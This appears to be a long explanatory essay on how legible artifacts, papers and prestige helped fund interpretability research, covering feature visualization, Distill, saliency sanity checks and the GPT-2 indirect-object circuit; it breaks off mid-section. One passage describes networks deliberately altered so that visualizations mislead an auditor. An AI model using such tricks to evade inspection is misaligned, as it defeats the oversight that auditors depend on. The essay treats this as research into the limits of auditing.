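# How publishable results and scientific prestige helped fund interpretability research

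## What interpretability research is and what funders need to see

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs, usually by examining its internal workings. Within AI safety, the wider effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, interpretability has drawn money and researchers more easily than work that relies on argument alone. Open Philanthropy, a large funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, sought interpretability proposals in a 2021 call, and companies such as Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have whole teams working on it. A common explanation is that interpretability researchers produce work that outsiders can see, check and respect.

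### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a large collection of simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies each number it receives from the units before it by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number, called its activation. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time over many examples until the network's outputs are good. The engineers end up with a system that works, but they do not know how it works. Looking inside does not immediately help because, as Anthropic explained in 2024, they find only a long list of activations with no obvious meaning.

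A language model that names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas may have memorized the question and answer as a pair from its training text, or it may have combined two separate facts. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports evidence that Claude combines the facts. The researchers found internal activity that represented Dallas being in Texas, and further activity that represented Austin being the capital of Texas. When they replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". If Claude had only memorized the pair, the swap should have made no difference.

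The Texas pattern is a feature, a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations (a particular mixture of neurons, with more of some and less of others). The route from Dallas through Texas to Austin is a circuit, a small set of connected features or components that carry out one identifiable computation. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler circuit from a toy model. The circuit has two parts and continues repeated text. If "Mr Dursley" has already appeared and the text now breaks off at "Mr D", one part has recorded that "urs" followed the earlier "D", and the other uses that record to make "urs" more likely to come next.

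Mechanistic interpretability aims to do this for whole networks by reverse engineering their parameters (weights and similar stored numbers) into algorithms a person can follow. Much of the field's vocabulary goes back to "Zoom In", a 2020 essay by Chris Olah and colleagues. Rai and colleagues compare the goal to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about what makes a study "mechanistic", and they use a broad definition that includes any work describing a model's internals. Anyone adding up the field's funding or papers also has to choose a definition, and the totals will depend on it.

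In language models, a neuron seems rarely to stand for just one feature. This can happen through superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so that single neurons respond to unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in a very small network that had to store five features in two dimensions, that is, in two numbers. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and lost the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, four fitted, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, all five fitted, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. An active feature then looks a little like its neighbours, but the confusion stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear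 how much of this carries over to real networks. They also could not find a definition of "feature" that satisfied them, and used one they called slightly circular, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network meant to undo superposition by splitting a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains the procedure without formulas. The first half of the SAE turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, and a penalty during training pushes most of them toward zero. The second half is trained to rebuild the original activations from the few that remain. If the rebuilt version is close, each position in the list is a candidate feature, and researchers (or another language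 model) name it by reading the texts that activate it.

In 2023 Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human evaluator who didn't know which were features and which were neurons rated the features much easier to interpret. By 2024 the company had extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then on public sale. These were a small subset of the model's features, and Anthropic estimated that finding all of them with the same method would take far more computation than training the model had. Tracing circuits was also slow. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a researcher needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words, and even then saw only a fraction of the computation.

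### Alignment by experiment and alignment by argument

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Some alignment researchers run experiments on trained models. Others do conceptual alignment work, which relies mainly on arguments, definitions or theorems.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, distinguishes kinds of alignment research by how people evaluate the results. A lot of it resembles ordinary science, in which somebody runs an experiment and proposes an interpretation, and others test what that interpretation predicts. People evaluate conceptual research mainly by thinking and arguing about it, and they have no known answer to check it against. Carlsmith's examples include clarifying how an AI system might come to seek power, and devising safety methods that no existing model is capable enough to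 test. One early case is AI safety via debate, a 2018 proposal to have AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. He counts philosophy and futurism as the same kind of work and thinks people have a fairly weak record of telling good from bad in those fields.

Carlsmith points out that researchers can now run experiments on questions about deceptive AI that were purely theoretical some years ago. Theorems are harder to classify, because a mathematician can check a proof, but whether the theorem is relevant to real AI systems remains a matter for argument.

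The Dallas study belongs on the experimental side because another team with access to the model could repeat the swap, and the swap could have failed. But it tests a claim about how one model answers one kind of question. People still have to settle by thinking and arguing whether this kind of understanding will ever make a dangerous system safe, as they do for the rest of alignment research.

### How machine learning researchers earn credit

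Machine learning researchers publish mainly at yearly conferences, also called venues. The most prestigious are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Authors submit papers by a fixed deadline. Several reviewers, most of whom write papers for the same conferences, comment on each paper without knowing who wrote it, and the authors reply. An area chair then recommends a decision based on the reviews and replies, and more senior chairs look at the doubtful cases. NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers to judge quality, clarity, significance and originality, including whether the evidence supports the claims and whether other researchers are likely to build on the work. Each reviewer also gives an overall score. According to Joanne, a poster on a forum about peer review, NeurIPS switched in 2025 from a ten-point scale to a six-point scale running from Strong Reject to Strong Accept.

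NeurIPS and ICLR accept only a minority of submissions. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 submissions to the main track that year, up from 9,467 in 2020, and 5,290 acceptances, or about one in four. ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 of 19,525 submissions, or 27.4 percent. Some 5,000 of those submissions were withdrawn before a decision, and about 39 percent of the rest were accepted.

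The chairs of NeurIPS acknowledged that review scores are a noisy measure. The conference's growth had forced them to rely on less experienced reviewers and area chairs. Some reviewers raised their scores only to end a discussion with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private. Area chairs argued for papers that reviewers disliked and sometimes had highly rated papers rejected. New topics were especially hard to review because few people were yet qualified to judge them. Interpretability was a new topic for most of the relevant years, so acceptance or rejection in those years is somewhat weaker evidence of a paper's quality than the conference's name might suggest.

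NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to penalise theory papers for lacking experiments, and its 2026 guidelines include a "Concept & Feasibility" category for ideas too large for one paper to validate. But papers in that category must still support their claims strongly and meet a high bar for significance and originality.

Researchers start to get credit for a paper once it is accepted. Others cite it, and search engines count the citations and use them to calculate figures such as the h-index, the largest number h such that a person has h papers with at least h citations each. Universities look at these records when they hire and promote, and grant panels read them as a sign that an applicant finishes projects. A doctoral student has only a few years to get papers accepted, so a conscientious supervisor may well steer the student away from a question that no conference will take, even if it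 is important. Workshops, the smaller meetings attached to the main conferences, are easier to get into but do much less for a career. This matters to adamShimi (2021), who writes in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, a post on a forum for alignment researchers, that when he saw conceptual alignment work at machine learning conferences at all, it was in workshops.

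### The funder's difficulty

Philanthropic foundations, government science agencies and AI companies all pay for interpretability research, but they choose what to fund in different ways. At a foundation such as Open Philanthropy, a few grant officers can back a project largely on their own judgement. A government agency such as the US National Science Foundation usually asks a panel of academics to rate proposals, so academic standing is deliberately part of the decision. A company pays its own staff, and its managers know the researchers and see their work before publication. They may also expect a better understanding of their product to be commercially useful.

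All of these funders have to judge work whose safety benefit, if there is one, lies years ahead. The funder of a vaccine trial can count infections, but someone who funds alignment research is trying to lower the chance of harm from more capable future AI systems. If the harm never comes, it will be hard to say which grants helped. Funders can't always rely on expert judgement either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, published by the UK's AI Security Institute) says that alignment research contains many "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and whose results humans judge with systematic flaws. The companies that do the research don't promise success. In 2024 Anthropic said it still needed to show that the safety-relevant features it was finding could improve safety, and in 2025 it placed interpretability among its "highest-risk,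 highest-reward investments".

In the meantime, funders look for progress that is "legible", meaning that someone outside the research group can recognise and assess it. A funder can assess it directly, for instance by watching a model's answer change from Austin to Sacramento, or rely on the judgement of others, for instance by noting that a paper got into NeurIPS. Watching the answer change gives the funder some information about the research itself, whereas acceptance at NeurIPS mostly reflects what a few reviewers thought of it, and I expect the two to differ fairly often.

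### The claim as a chain

The explanation that interpretability owed its funding to publishable results and prestige has four steps. Interpretability research produces artifacts, meaning things others can look at or use, such as images, demonstrations, tools or datasets. Artifacts lead to papers, and papers build the reputation of the researchers and the field. All three make it easier for a funder to say yes.

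People close to the field have said similar things for years. A commenter on *A rocket interpretability analogy*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, compared the focus on interpretability to "searching under the light", like the man in the old joke who looks for his keys beneath a street lamp because he can see there. The commenter argued that interpretability is legible and lets people show that they have done something nontrivial. This is an observer's view, not a funder's explanation of a decision, and interpretability could still be the right thing to study even if the commenter is correct about its appeal.

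One finding that would count against the chain from published results to prestige to funding is that the money came before the papers, because then the papers cannot have attracted it. Anthropic says it has invested significantly in interpretability since its founding in 2021, before it had published any results of its own. But Olah was among the founders and brought a reputation from earlier work, so this is not a counterexample. It does suggest that the standing of particular people mattered more there than any conference's approval.

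The link from artifacts to papers may also be weaker than it sounds. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, report that most early mechanistic work came out on blogs and forums, which research databases do not index. Their search of one such database for 2024 found 23 publications on mechanistic interpretability and machine learning, compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning". Labels explain part of the gap, since many authors do relevant work under other names. Still, if funders paid for mechanistic interpretability while most of it was on blogs, peer review can explain only part of their willingness to fund it, and the artifacts must have influenced them directly or through word of mouth.

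A third possibility is that funders paid for interpretability because of who was available to do it. adamShimi thought experimental alignment research had grown more than conceptual research because it sits within machine learning, is experimental, and uses skills that universities already teach. The first two reasons fit well with the explanation that publishable results bring prestige, which helps attract funding. The third could explain the funding without prestige. If thousands of graduates can train a small network and very few can do useful conceptual work, a funder will end up making more experimental grants even if she doesn't care about prestige.

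Finally, the chain would be in doubt if other safety topics with equally good papers and demonstrations had failed to attract money, or if funders had backed conceptual researchers just as readily when they asked. It would also be in doubt if grant officers, in their written reasons, focused on the expected safety benefit and hardly mentioned publications or track records, although people do not always write down what persuaded them.

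## Images and demonstrations that outsiders could look at

People outside machine learning first encountered interpretability research through pictures. Researchers made most of these pictures from networks that recognise objects in photographs, using feature visualization, a technique whose core idea dates from 2009.

### How feature visualization works

In feature visualization, a researcher picks a neuron and adjusts a picture until that neuron's activation is as high as she can get it. The network's weights stay fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights and keeps the photographs fixed.

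The image starts as random noise. A computer calculates the gradient of the neuron's activation when the network processes the image, which shows whether slightly brightening each pixel would raise or lower the activation, and by how much. It then adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats the process. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) used 2,560 of these steps for each image.

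On its own this recipe gives pictures that nobody can read. They fill up with fine speckle, which activates the neuron strongly although nothing like it occurs in photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert didn't fully understand why. Part of the cause seems to be that these networks shrink the image in regular jumps of several pixels, which leaves checkerboard patterns in the gradient. To get something readable, the researcher subtracts a penalty R(x) and looks for the picture that maximises

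a(x) − R(x).

One common penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so speckled pictures get a larger penalty than smooth shapes. In an invented example, a speckled picture has an activation of 10 and a penalty of 9, while a picture of a smooth curve has an activation of 6 and a penalty of 2. Subtracting the penalty leaves the speckled picture with a score of 1 and the curve with a score of 4, so the curve now ranks higher.

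Researchers can also get the penalty's effect in other ways. For most of their pictures, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by a few pixels, rotated it by up to five degrees and resized it slightly before each step. These changes disrupt patterns that depend on exact pixel positions, but not curves. They also encoded the picture in a way that discourages fine detail.

All of these methods have drawbacks. Penalties on fine detail also remove real edges. The most photorealistic pictures come from using a second model that has learned what natural images look like. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warned that it may then be unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the second model. So researchers themselves add some of what makes a visualization attractive.

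A picture optimised to activate a neuron typically looks like a dense, oddly coloured collage of fur, eyes, curves or wheels, and it can mislead even an expert. One neuron's picture showed two eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When the researchers optimised several pictures to differ from one another, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so they concluded that the neuron mostly responded to the texture of fur. Photographs that activated it supported this conclusion, including one of a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of a dog's coat. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars, which no single picture could have shown.

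### From DeepDream to Golden Gate Claude

*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a post on Google's research blog, introduced the pictures that people soon called DeepDream. Some started from noise and ended as recognisable bananas. Pictures meant to show dumbbells came out with muscular arms attached, and the researchers guessed that the network had never been shown a dumbbell without somebody holding it. The technique was meant to help find mistakes like this, which a test of the network's accuracy might have missed.

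The strangest pictures came from a looser procedure, in which the researchers gave the network an ordinary photograph, chose a layer, and amplified whatever that layer detected. If a cloud looked slightly like a bird, each round made it more birdlike, until a detailed bird appeared. The network had learned mostly from pictures of animals, so many of the shapes it produced were animals, including a "Pig-Snail" and a "Dog-Fish". Mordvintsev and colleagues wondered whether artists might use the method. In the technology press, Digital Trends' *Google Inceptionism may be cooler than the real thing* called the work a "fascinating leap forward". Five years later, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Zoom In* that a DeepDream image had "sparked a great deal of excitement" in the field.

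The 2017 article on feature visualization was more systematic, with an appendix of pictures for every channel of the network GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1. A channel is a group of neurons that apply the same detector at different places in the image. In 2018 Google released the software as a free library called Lucid. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) announced the library, along with notebooks that let readers reproduce the pictures in a browser by clicking a button.

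In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues tried to show a whole layer of a network at once. They ran one million photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded one layer's activations at one random spot in each, which gave them a million lists of several hundred numbers. A program arranged the lists on a flat sheet so that similar lists lay close together. They then drew a grid over the sheet, averaged the activations in each square, and made a feature visualization of every average. The resulting activation atlas was a map that readers could explore, with animal heads in one corner, fur and paws further down, then sand, then open water.

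The atlas also led to testable predictions. On a map comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark", Carter and colleagues noticed an icon that seemed to combine a shark's teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching of a baseball. They pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer changed to great white shark. They then tried ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each, with patches of random noise for comparison, and changed the answer to the intended one in about two images out of five. They acknowledged that they had tested only one network, that some comparisons gave no usable patch, and that computer-designed patches worked far better. They also said the atlases weren't yet much help to people trying to improve a model.

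OpenAI, where Olah now worked, presented the same research to a wider audience as a safety matter. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* explained that engineers can review ordinary software line by line before using it for something critical, but can't do the same for a neural network. Its main example was a patch of noodles that made the network mistake a frying pan for a wok 45 percent of the time, and some of the other patches it mentioned worked as often as 93 percent of the time. The post ended by inviting readers who wanted to open the black box to apply for a job. The technology news site VentureBeat interviewed Olah for its story *OpenAI and Google detail activation atlases, a technique for visualizing AI decision-making*.

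When researchers turned to language models, they no longer had a natural picture to show, because features in these models respond to text. They built web pages instead. In 2023, Anthropic published features it had extracted with sparse autoencoders, along with a browser where readers could click on any feature and see the passages that activated it most. Neuronpedia, a public website, now does the same for features from several organisations' models.

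Anthropic's most popular demonstration came in May 2024. Its researchers had found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that was active when text or an image concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. They held that feature at many times its usual maximum activation and let the public talk to the altered model, called Golden Gate Claude, for about a day. The model suggested that a user with ten dollars to spend drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and it described itself as the bridge when asked what it looked like. *The New York Times* and *Wired* had covered the underlying research that week.

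The bridge model was funny, but it also gave the same kind of evidence as the swap of Texas for California, because the researchers changed one internal quantity and the model's behaviour changed in the way their label predicted. The public couldn't see that change, and a company could get a fairly similar chatbot by instructing an ordinary model to be obsessed with the bridge. Anthropic said it hadn't done this, and there's no reason to doubt it, but people chatting with the model had to trust that the behaviour came from the internal change.

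The most noticed demonstration of 2025 was the research with the Dallas example, which Anthropic released in March. The researchers also found that when Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, it had activity for the rhyme word "rabbit" before it began the second line. When they suppressed that activity, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Two months after the release, Anthropic published tools that let outsiders draw similar diagrams for smaller, openly available models. *MIT Technology Review* covered the research, and in January 2026 it put mechanistic interpretability on its yearly list of ten breakthrough technologies.

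Over these ten years the demonstrations became better evidence but harder for outsiders to judge by looking. Anyone could see the dog in the clouds, though it proved little. The rhyming experiment supports a specific claim about how a model works, but a reader needs the diagrams, the model and probably some training to check it.

### Distill

Four of these works (*Feature Visualization*, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, the activation atlas and *Zoom In*) appeared in Distill, an online journal that Shan Carter and Chris Olah founded while at Google Brain, Google's AI research group. The founders wanted artifacts such as images and demonstrations to earn academic credit, and they later wrote about how well this had worked.

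The journal *Distill* launched on 20 March 2017. Carter and Olah (2017), in *Distill*, argued that no machine learning venue specialised in explanations and interactive diagrams, and that a printed format couldn't hold them. Such work therefore didn't count as "real academic contributions", and the people who did it missed out on the support that academics get. Nielsen (2017), writing in *Distill* as a member of its steering committee, said the journal would have the standard registration numbers of a scholarly journal and its articles would appear in Google Scholar, so that authors could get credit for them. OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research, the research arm of the start-up investor Y Combinator, supported the launch.

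The journal had a companion prize for clear explanations of machine learning, which gave each winner $10,000. The prize had an initial endowment of $125,000, and Distill's page for it lists the donors as DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jeff Dean of Google. Open Philanthropy also handled the logistics. The prize was legally separate from the journal, and work published anywhere could win it.

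Open Philanthropy contributed $25,000 to the Distill prize. Its *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* lists three possible benefits. The prize might encourage a culture of understanding machine learning systems thoroughly. It might help Open Philanthropy meet researchers who could think and write clearly, and who might also be more open to discussing the risks of advanced AI. Clearer explanation might also eventually make machine learning more interpretable, but Open Philanthropy said this "was not a major consideration in our decision". It also estimated a 60 percent chance that the prize would have gone ahead just as well without its money.

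This grant was small and went to a prize for explanation in general, so it is weak evidence about why anyone funded interpretability research. It does show that a funder in 2017 valued clear public work partly as a way to find people. An attractive artifact could help a researcher by starting a relationship with a funder before anyone asked whether the artifact was correct.

After a little over a year, Distill's editors (2018) reported more than a million unique readers and an average of 23 citations for each of the journal's 12 papers. They calculated that this average would put Distill in the top 2 percent of indexed journals, but said the comparison was somewhat unfair because a journal that publishes very little can more easily publish only papers with impact. Some articles came with notebooks, which more than 6,000 readers had opened, about 3 percent of those who had viewed the articles.

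Reviewers discussed submissions on GitHub, a site where programmers share and comment on code, and readers could read the discussion once the article was published. The editors also helped authors with design and writing, which could take 20 to 80 hours per article. The same volunteers then had to decide whether to accept the work they had helped make. In 2018 they admitted that this had led to slow and indecisive reviews. They also hadn't awarded the first prize, for which they had received 59 submissions, some of them lecture series many hours long.

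In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), the publishing executive Kent Anderson questioned Distill's independence from Google. Of the 26 authorships in its first ten articles, he counted 21 by Google employees and 12 by the journal's own editors, with some overlap. He found no sign that Distill was a legal entity separate from Google, which owned its web address, and the editors did not reply when he wrote to them. He found it tempting to dismiss Distill as a "corporate vanity journal", though he thought parts of it were interesting. The editors did bring in other researchers to handle their own papers. Ian Goodfellow, then a well-known researcher at Google Brain, oversaw the review of *Feature Visualization*, and Phillip Isola oversaw that of the activation atlas. But a hiring committee that relies on a journal's independence could reasonably have given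 these articles less weight than a NeurIPS paper.

On 2 July 2021 the editors announced a one-year hiatus, which they said might become indefinite. Volunteers were burnt out. They had often spent 50 hours or more on an early article, and mentoring authors whom they might have to reject was difficult for everyone. The editors had also held back some of their own articles, which they thought readers would value, because publishing them would look corrupt.

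The editors also gave up the theory on which they had founded the journal, that publishing unconventional work in a journal would make institutions take it more seriously. According to Distill (2021), this had made little difference, because more liberal institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared and "more conservative institutions remain unmoved". They thought the real obstacles were the effort these articles required and the rare combination of scientific and design skill they called for. They now recommended that most authors publish on their own websites.

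This is the editors' impression after four years, and they didn't publish any data on hiring or grants to support it. But they were in a good position to judge, and saying it went against their interest. If they were right, interpretability's pictures gained little of their standing from peer-reviewed publication, and readers who were impressed were responding to the articles themselves or the names on them.

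### Do the pictures tell the truth?

A saliency map, a related kind of picture, is meant to mark the parts of a photograph that mattered most to the network's answer, usually with bright patches over, for example, the bird in a photograph of a bird. The maps are appealing because the patches tend to fall where a person would look. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the network at all.

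"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether these maps reflect what a network has learned. One test replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back, and made a new map at each stage. Random weights contain nothing learned from the data, so if the map hardly changes, it can't have been explaining what the network had learned. Another test shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt", and trained the network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of the wrong labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps ought to differ from those of a properly trained network.

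Two of the methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, failed because their maps stayed almost the same when the network's weights were random. Their maps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no training or neural network. The simplest method, which uses the gradient directly, passed, and so did GradCAM.

Other methods were more misleading to anyone judging the maps by eye. With Integrated Gradients, for example, the bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, so a viewer would have seen what looked like an explanation of a network that no longer worked. But when the researchers took into account which pixels the method marked as evidence for the answer and which as evidence against it, the similarity to the original map dropped to around zero almost immediately.

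The test has itself drawn criticism. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) treats it as a causal experiment in which confounding factors other than the network's learned weights, such as the task, may affect how similar the maps look. On custom tasks designed to remove these factors, guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient method, so a method that fails the check may still suit some purposes. The criticism has less bearing on the warning about judging maps by eye, and researchers have kept using the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, applies it to a new method and finds that the maps change a great deal when the weights do.

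Saliency maps and feature visualizations are used to answer different questions, so Adebayo and colleagues' results don't carry over directly. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested feature visualizations on people. Participants saw pictures that strongly activated one channel in InceptionV1 and others that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. The example pictures were either synthetic, made by the method of the 2017 article, or ordinary photographs. One experiment had ten participants and another had 23.

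With the synthetic pictures, people chose correctly 82 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent, so the pictures do carry information. But with ordinary photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline, people got 92 percent, and on the trials they got right they were also more confident and nearly four seconds faster. When participants saw one example picture instead of nine, they scored 65 percent with synthetic pictures and 73 percent with photographs. People who knew the technique did no better than people who didn't. Channels that the researchers had selected as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones, which slightly eases the worry that published examples were unrepresentative.

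The design favoured photographs in one respect. The two new images were also photographs, so a participant could succeed by matching anything that usually appears alongside the feature. If a channel responded to dumbbells, and dumbbells in photographs always appeared with arms, a participant could choose correctly by picking the image with the arm. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had argued for synthetic pictures because optimisation separates what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it. Borowski and colleagues measured how well people predict a channel's response to photographs, which is a reasonable thing to want from an explanation, but this doesn't settle which kind of picture better explains the cause.

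Robert Geirhos, Roland Zimmermann and Wieland Brendel, who had all worked on that study, went further with two new colleagues in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023). They altered image networks so that the visualizations would be wrong. In one version they added a small circuit that could tell photographs from the synthetic images that arise during optimisation. The network processed photographs as before, but the added circuit took over when it detected a synthetic image. The optimiser then produced a picture that the researchers had chosen, unrelated to the unit's normal function, so someone who checked the network only through visualizations would have learned nothing true about that unit.

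Nobody has suggested that ordinary training builds such a circuit, so the immediate worry is that a developer could build one to deceive an auditor. But when Geirhos and colleagues examined an ordinary network, they found that it processed synthetic images quite differently from photographs in most of its layers. They also argued that, without further assumptions about a network, no visualization of this kind is guaranteed to show how it behaves on other inputs.

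Olah and colleagues had already given the best defence in 2020, three years before those results. In *Zoom In* they claimed that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves, and they gave seven arguments, only one of which was feature visualization. The photographs that activated the neurons most strongly contained curves in the expected orientation. Artificial drawings of curves also activated the neurons, but straight lines did not activate them strongly. When the researchers rotated an image, one neuron's activation faded as the next one's rose. They could read a method for detecting curves from the weights leading into the neurons, and later neurons used the output to detect circles and spirals. Finally, they set the weights by hand based on their understanding of the method, and the handmade version behaved much like the original. On this view, a visualization is a hypothesis about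 what a neuron does, which the researcher has to test by other means.

That defence works for curve detectors, which people had studied at length. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that some of their tests became laborious for more complicated features, such as one for dogs' heads, though they thought a visualization and a set of photographs together were already strong evidence. The 2017 article had also been modest: "By itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding." The researchers thus claimed less for their pictures than a reader might have concluded from them. Someone who saw only the pictures, in a newspaper or a presentation, would have seen the hypothesis but not the tests of it.

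### Whether pictures persuade people

Psychologists have tested whether vivid pictures make people believe the research behind them, but their experiments used coloured brain scans and had nothing to do with AI.

In *Seeing is believing* (2008), David McCabe and Alan Castel gave students short articles about brain research. Some contained bad reasoning, such as the claim that watching television helps with mathematics because both activate the same part of the brain. Students rated an article's scientific reasoning more highly when it came with a brain image than when the same text came with a bar chart or no picture. Many people cited the study as proof that brain scans unduly persuade the public.

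Robert Michael and colleagues tried to repeat McCabe and Castel's result in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (2013). They ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 participants and combined their results with the original ones. They concluded that a brain image had little or no influence on whether people agreed with an article. Their estimate deserves more weight than the original because it is based on many more participants.

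The replications may not carry over well to interpretability funding, since a brain scan next to a news story is not much like a model that calls itself a bridge, and a student reading a page of text is not much like a grant officer with weeks to investigate. But they do remove the simplest argument that interpretability's pictures are persuasive, which is that people generally believe whatever comes with a scientific-looking image.

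The experiments also did not test whether images attract readers, which may be the more important effect. The psychologists gave participants an article to read and measured whether they agreed with it, but outside the laboratory people choose what to read. A picture of a dog in the clouds could draw many readers to a subject without making any of them more credulous, and a few of those readers may have been students choosing a field or people with money to give.

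## How a small finding becomes a conference paper

Students drawn to interpretability by the pictures still needed to publish. The field suits that need because researchers can divide the question of how a language model works into small ones. A researcher picks one behaviour in one model, proposes which components produce it, and changes those components to see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. The study has a result even if nobody ever explains the rest of the model. It fits into the nine or ten pages that a conference allows, and reviewers can judge whether the experiment supports the claim without agreeing on what would make AI safe. Many of these studies also use small models that anyone can download, so a doctoral student can do them without a company's computers.

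### Mary, John and GPT-2

The best-known study of this kind, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), appeared at ICLR in 2023. It examined how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes a sentence missing its last word. In the main example, Mary and John have gone to the store, and the text breaks off at "John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the researchers called the task indirect object identification. They generated thousands of such sentences from 15 templates by filling in random names, places and objects.

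They chose the task partly because a person can state a simple method for it. The method is to list the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), cross out any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

They measured the model's performance with its logits, the raw scores that a language model gives to every possible next word before converting them into probabilities. The logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so "Mary" was typically about 35 times as likely as "John". "Mary" scored higher than "John" in 99.3 percent of the sentences. But the logit difference leaves out every other word, and on average the model gave "Mary" a probability of only 49 percent. A later study of the same task, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), reports an accuracy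 of 79.7 percent for the same model, presumably because it did not limit the choice to the two names.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head gives a weight to each word so far and copies information from the words with the largest weights. Researchers say the head "attends" to those words. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's output to find which of the 144 heads produced the answer.

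Their method, path patching, compares two versions of a sentence. The researchers run the model on the original, then on a version with three unrelated names, such as one in which Alice and Bob go to the store and Carol gives somebody a drink, so that no name is the obvious answer. They then run the original again, but replace one head's output with its output from the second version, only along the direct route from that head to the component they are studying. If the logit difference drops sharply, the head was supplying information that the component needed.

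Three heads in the later layers had the largest positive effect on the output. They attended mainly to "Mary", and Wang and colleagues named them Name Mover Heads. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. Two other heads instead lowered the score of the name they attended to. Wang and colleagues guessed that these Negative Name Mover Heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

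Working backward, the researchers next looked for why the Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Path patching pointed to four heads, the S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject), which attend to the second "John" and send a signal that steers the Name Mover Heads away from that name. The signal mostly carries the position of the first "John" and, to a lesser extent, the name itself. Earlier in the model, Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has already occurred. Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads together do the same job, using the two-part mechanism that continues "Mr D" with "urs". Here the mechanism marks a position instead of continuing text, so a researcher who knew only its usual function would have misjudged its role.

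Wang and colleagues then switched off all three Name Mover Heads. To their surprise, the logit difference dropped by only 5 percent, because other heads took over the job. They added eight of these as Backup Name Mover Heads. They suspected the backups came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

The finished circuit had 26 heads in seven classes. Wang and colleagues gave its size as 1.1 percent of the model, counting each head separately at every position in the sentence. The circuit uses 18 percent of the model's heads.

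### Three tests of the circuit

A plausible explanation involving 26 heads could still be wrong, so Wang and colleagues proposed three tests and reported a number for each. All three use the average logit difference, F, of the whole model M or of the circuit C alone. To isolate the circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on the three-name sentences.

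Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the whole model. The circuit scored 3.10, or 87 percent of the model's 3.56.

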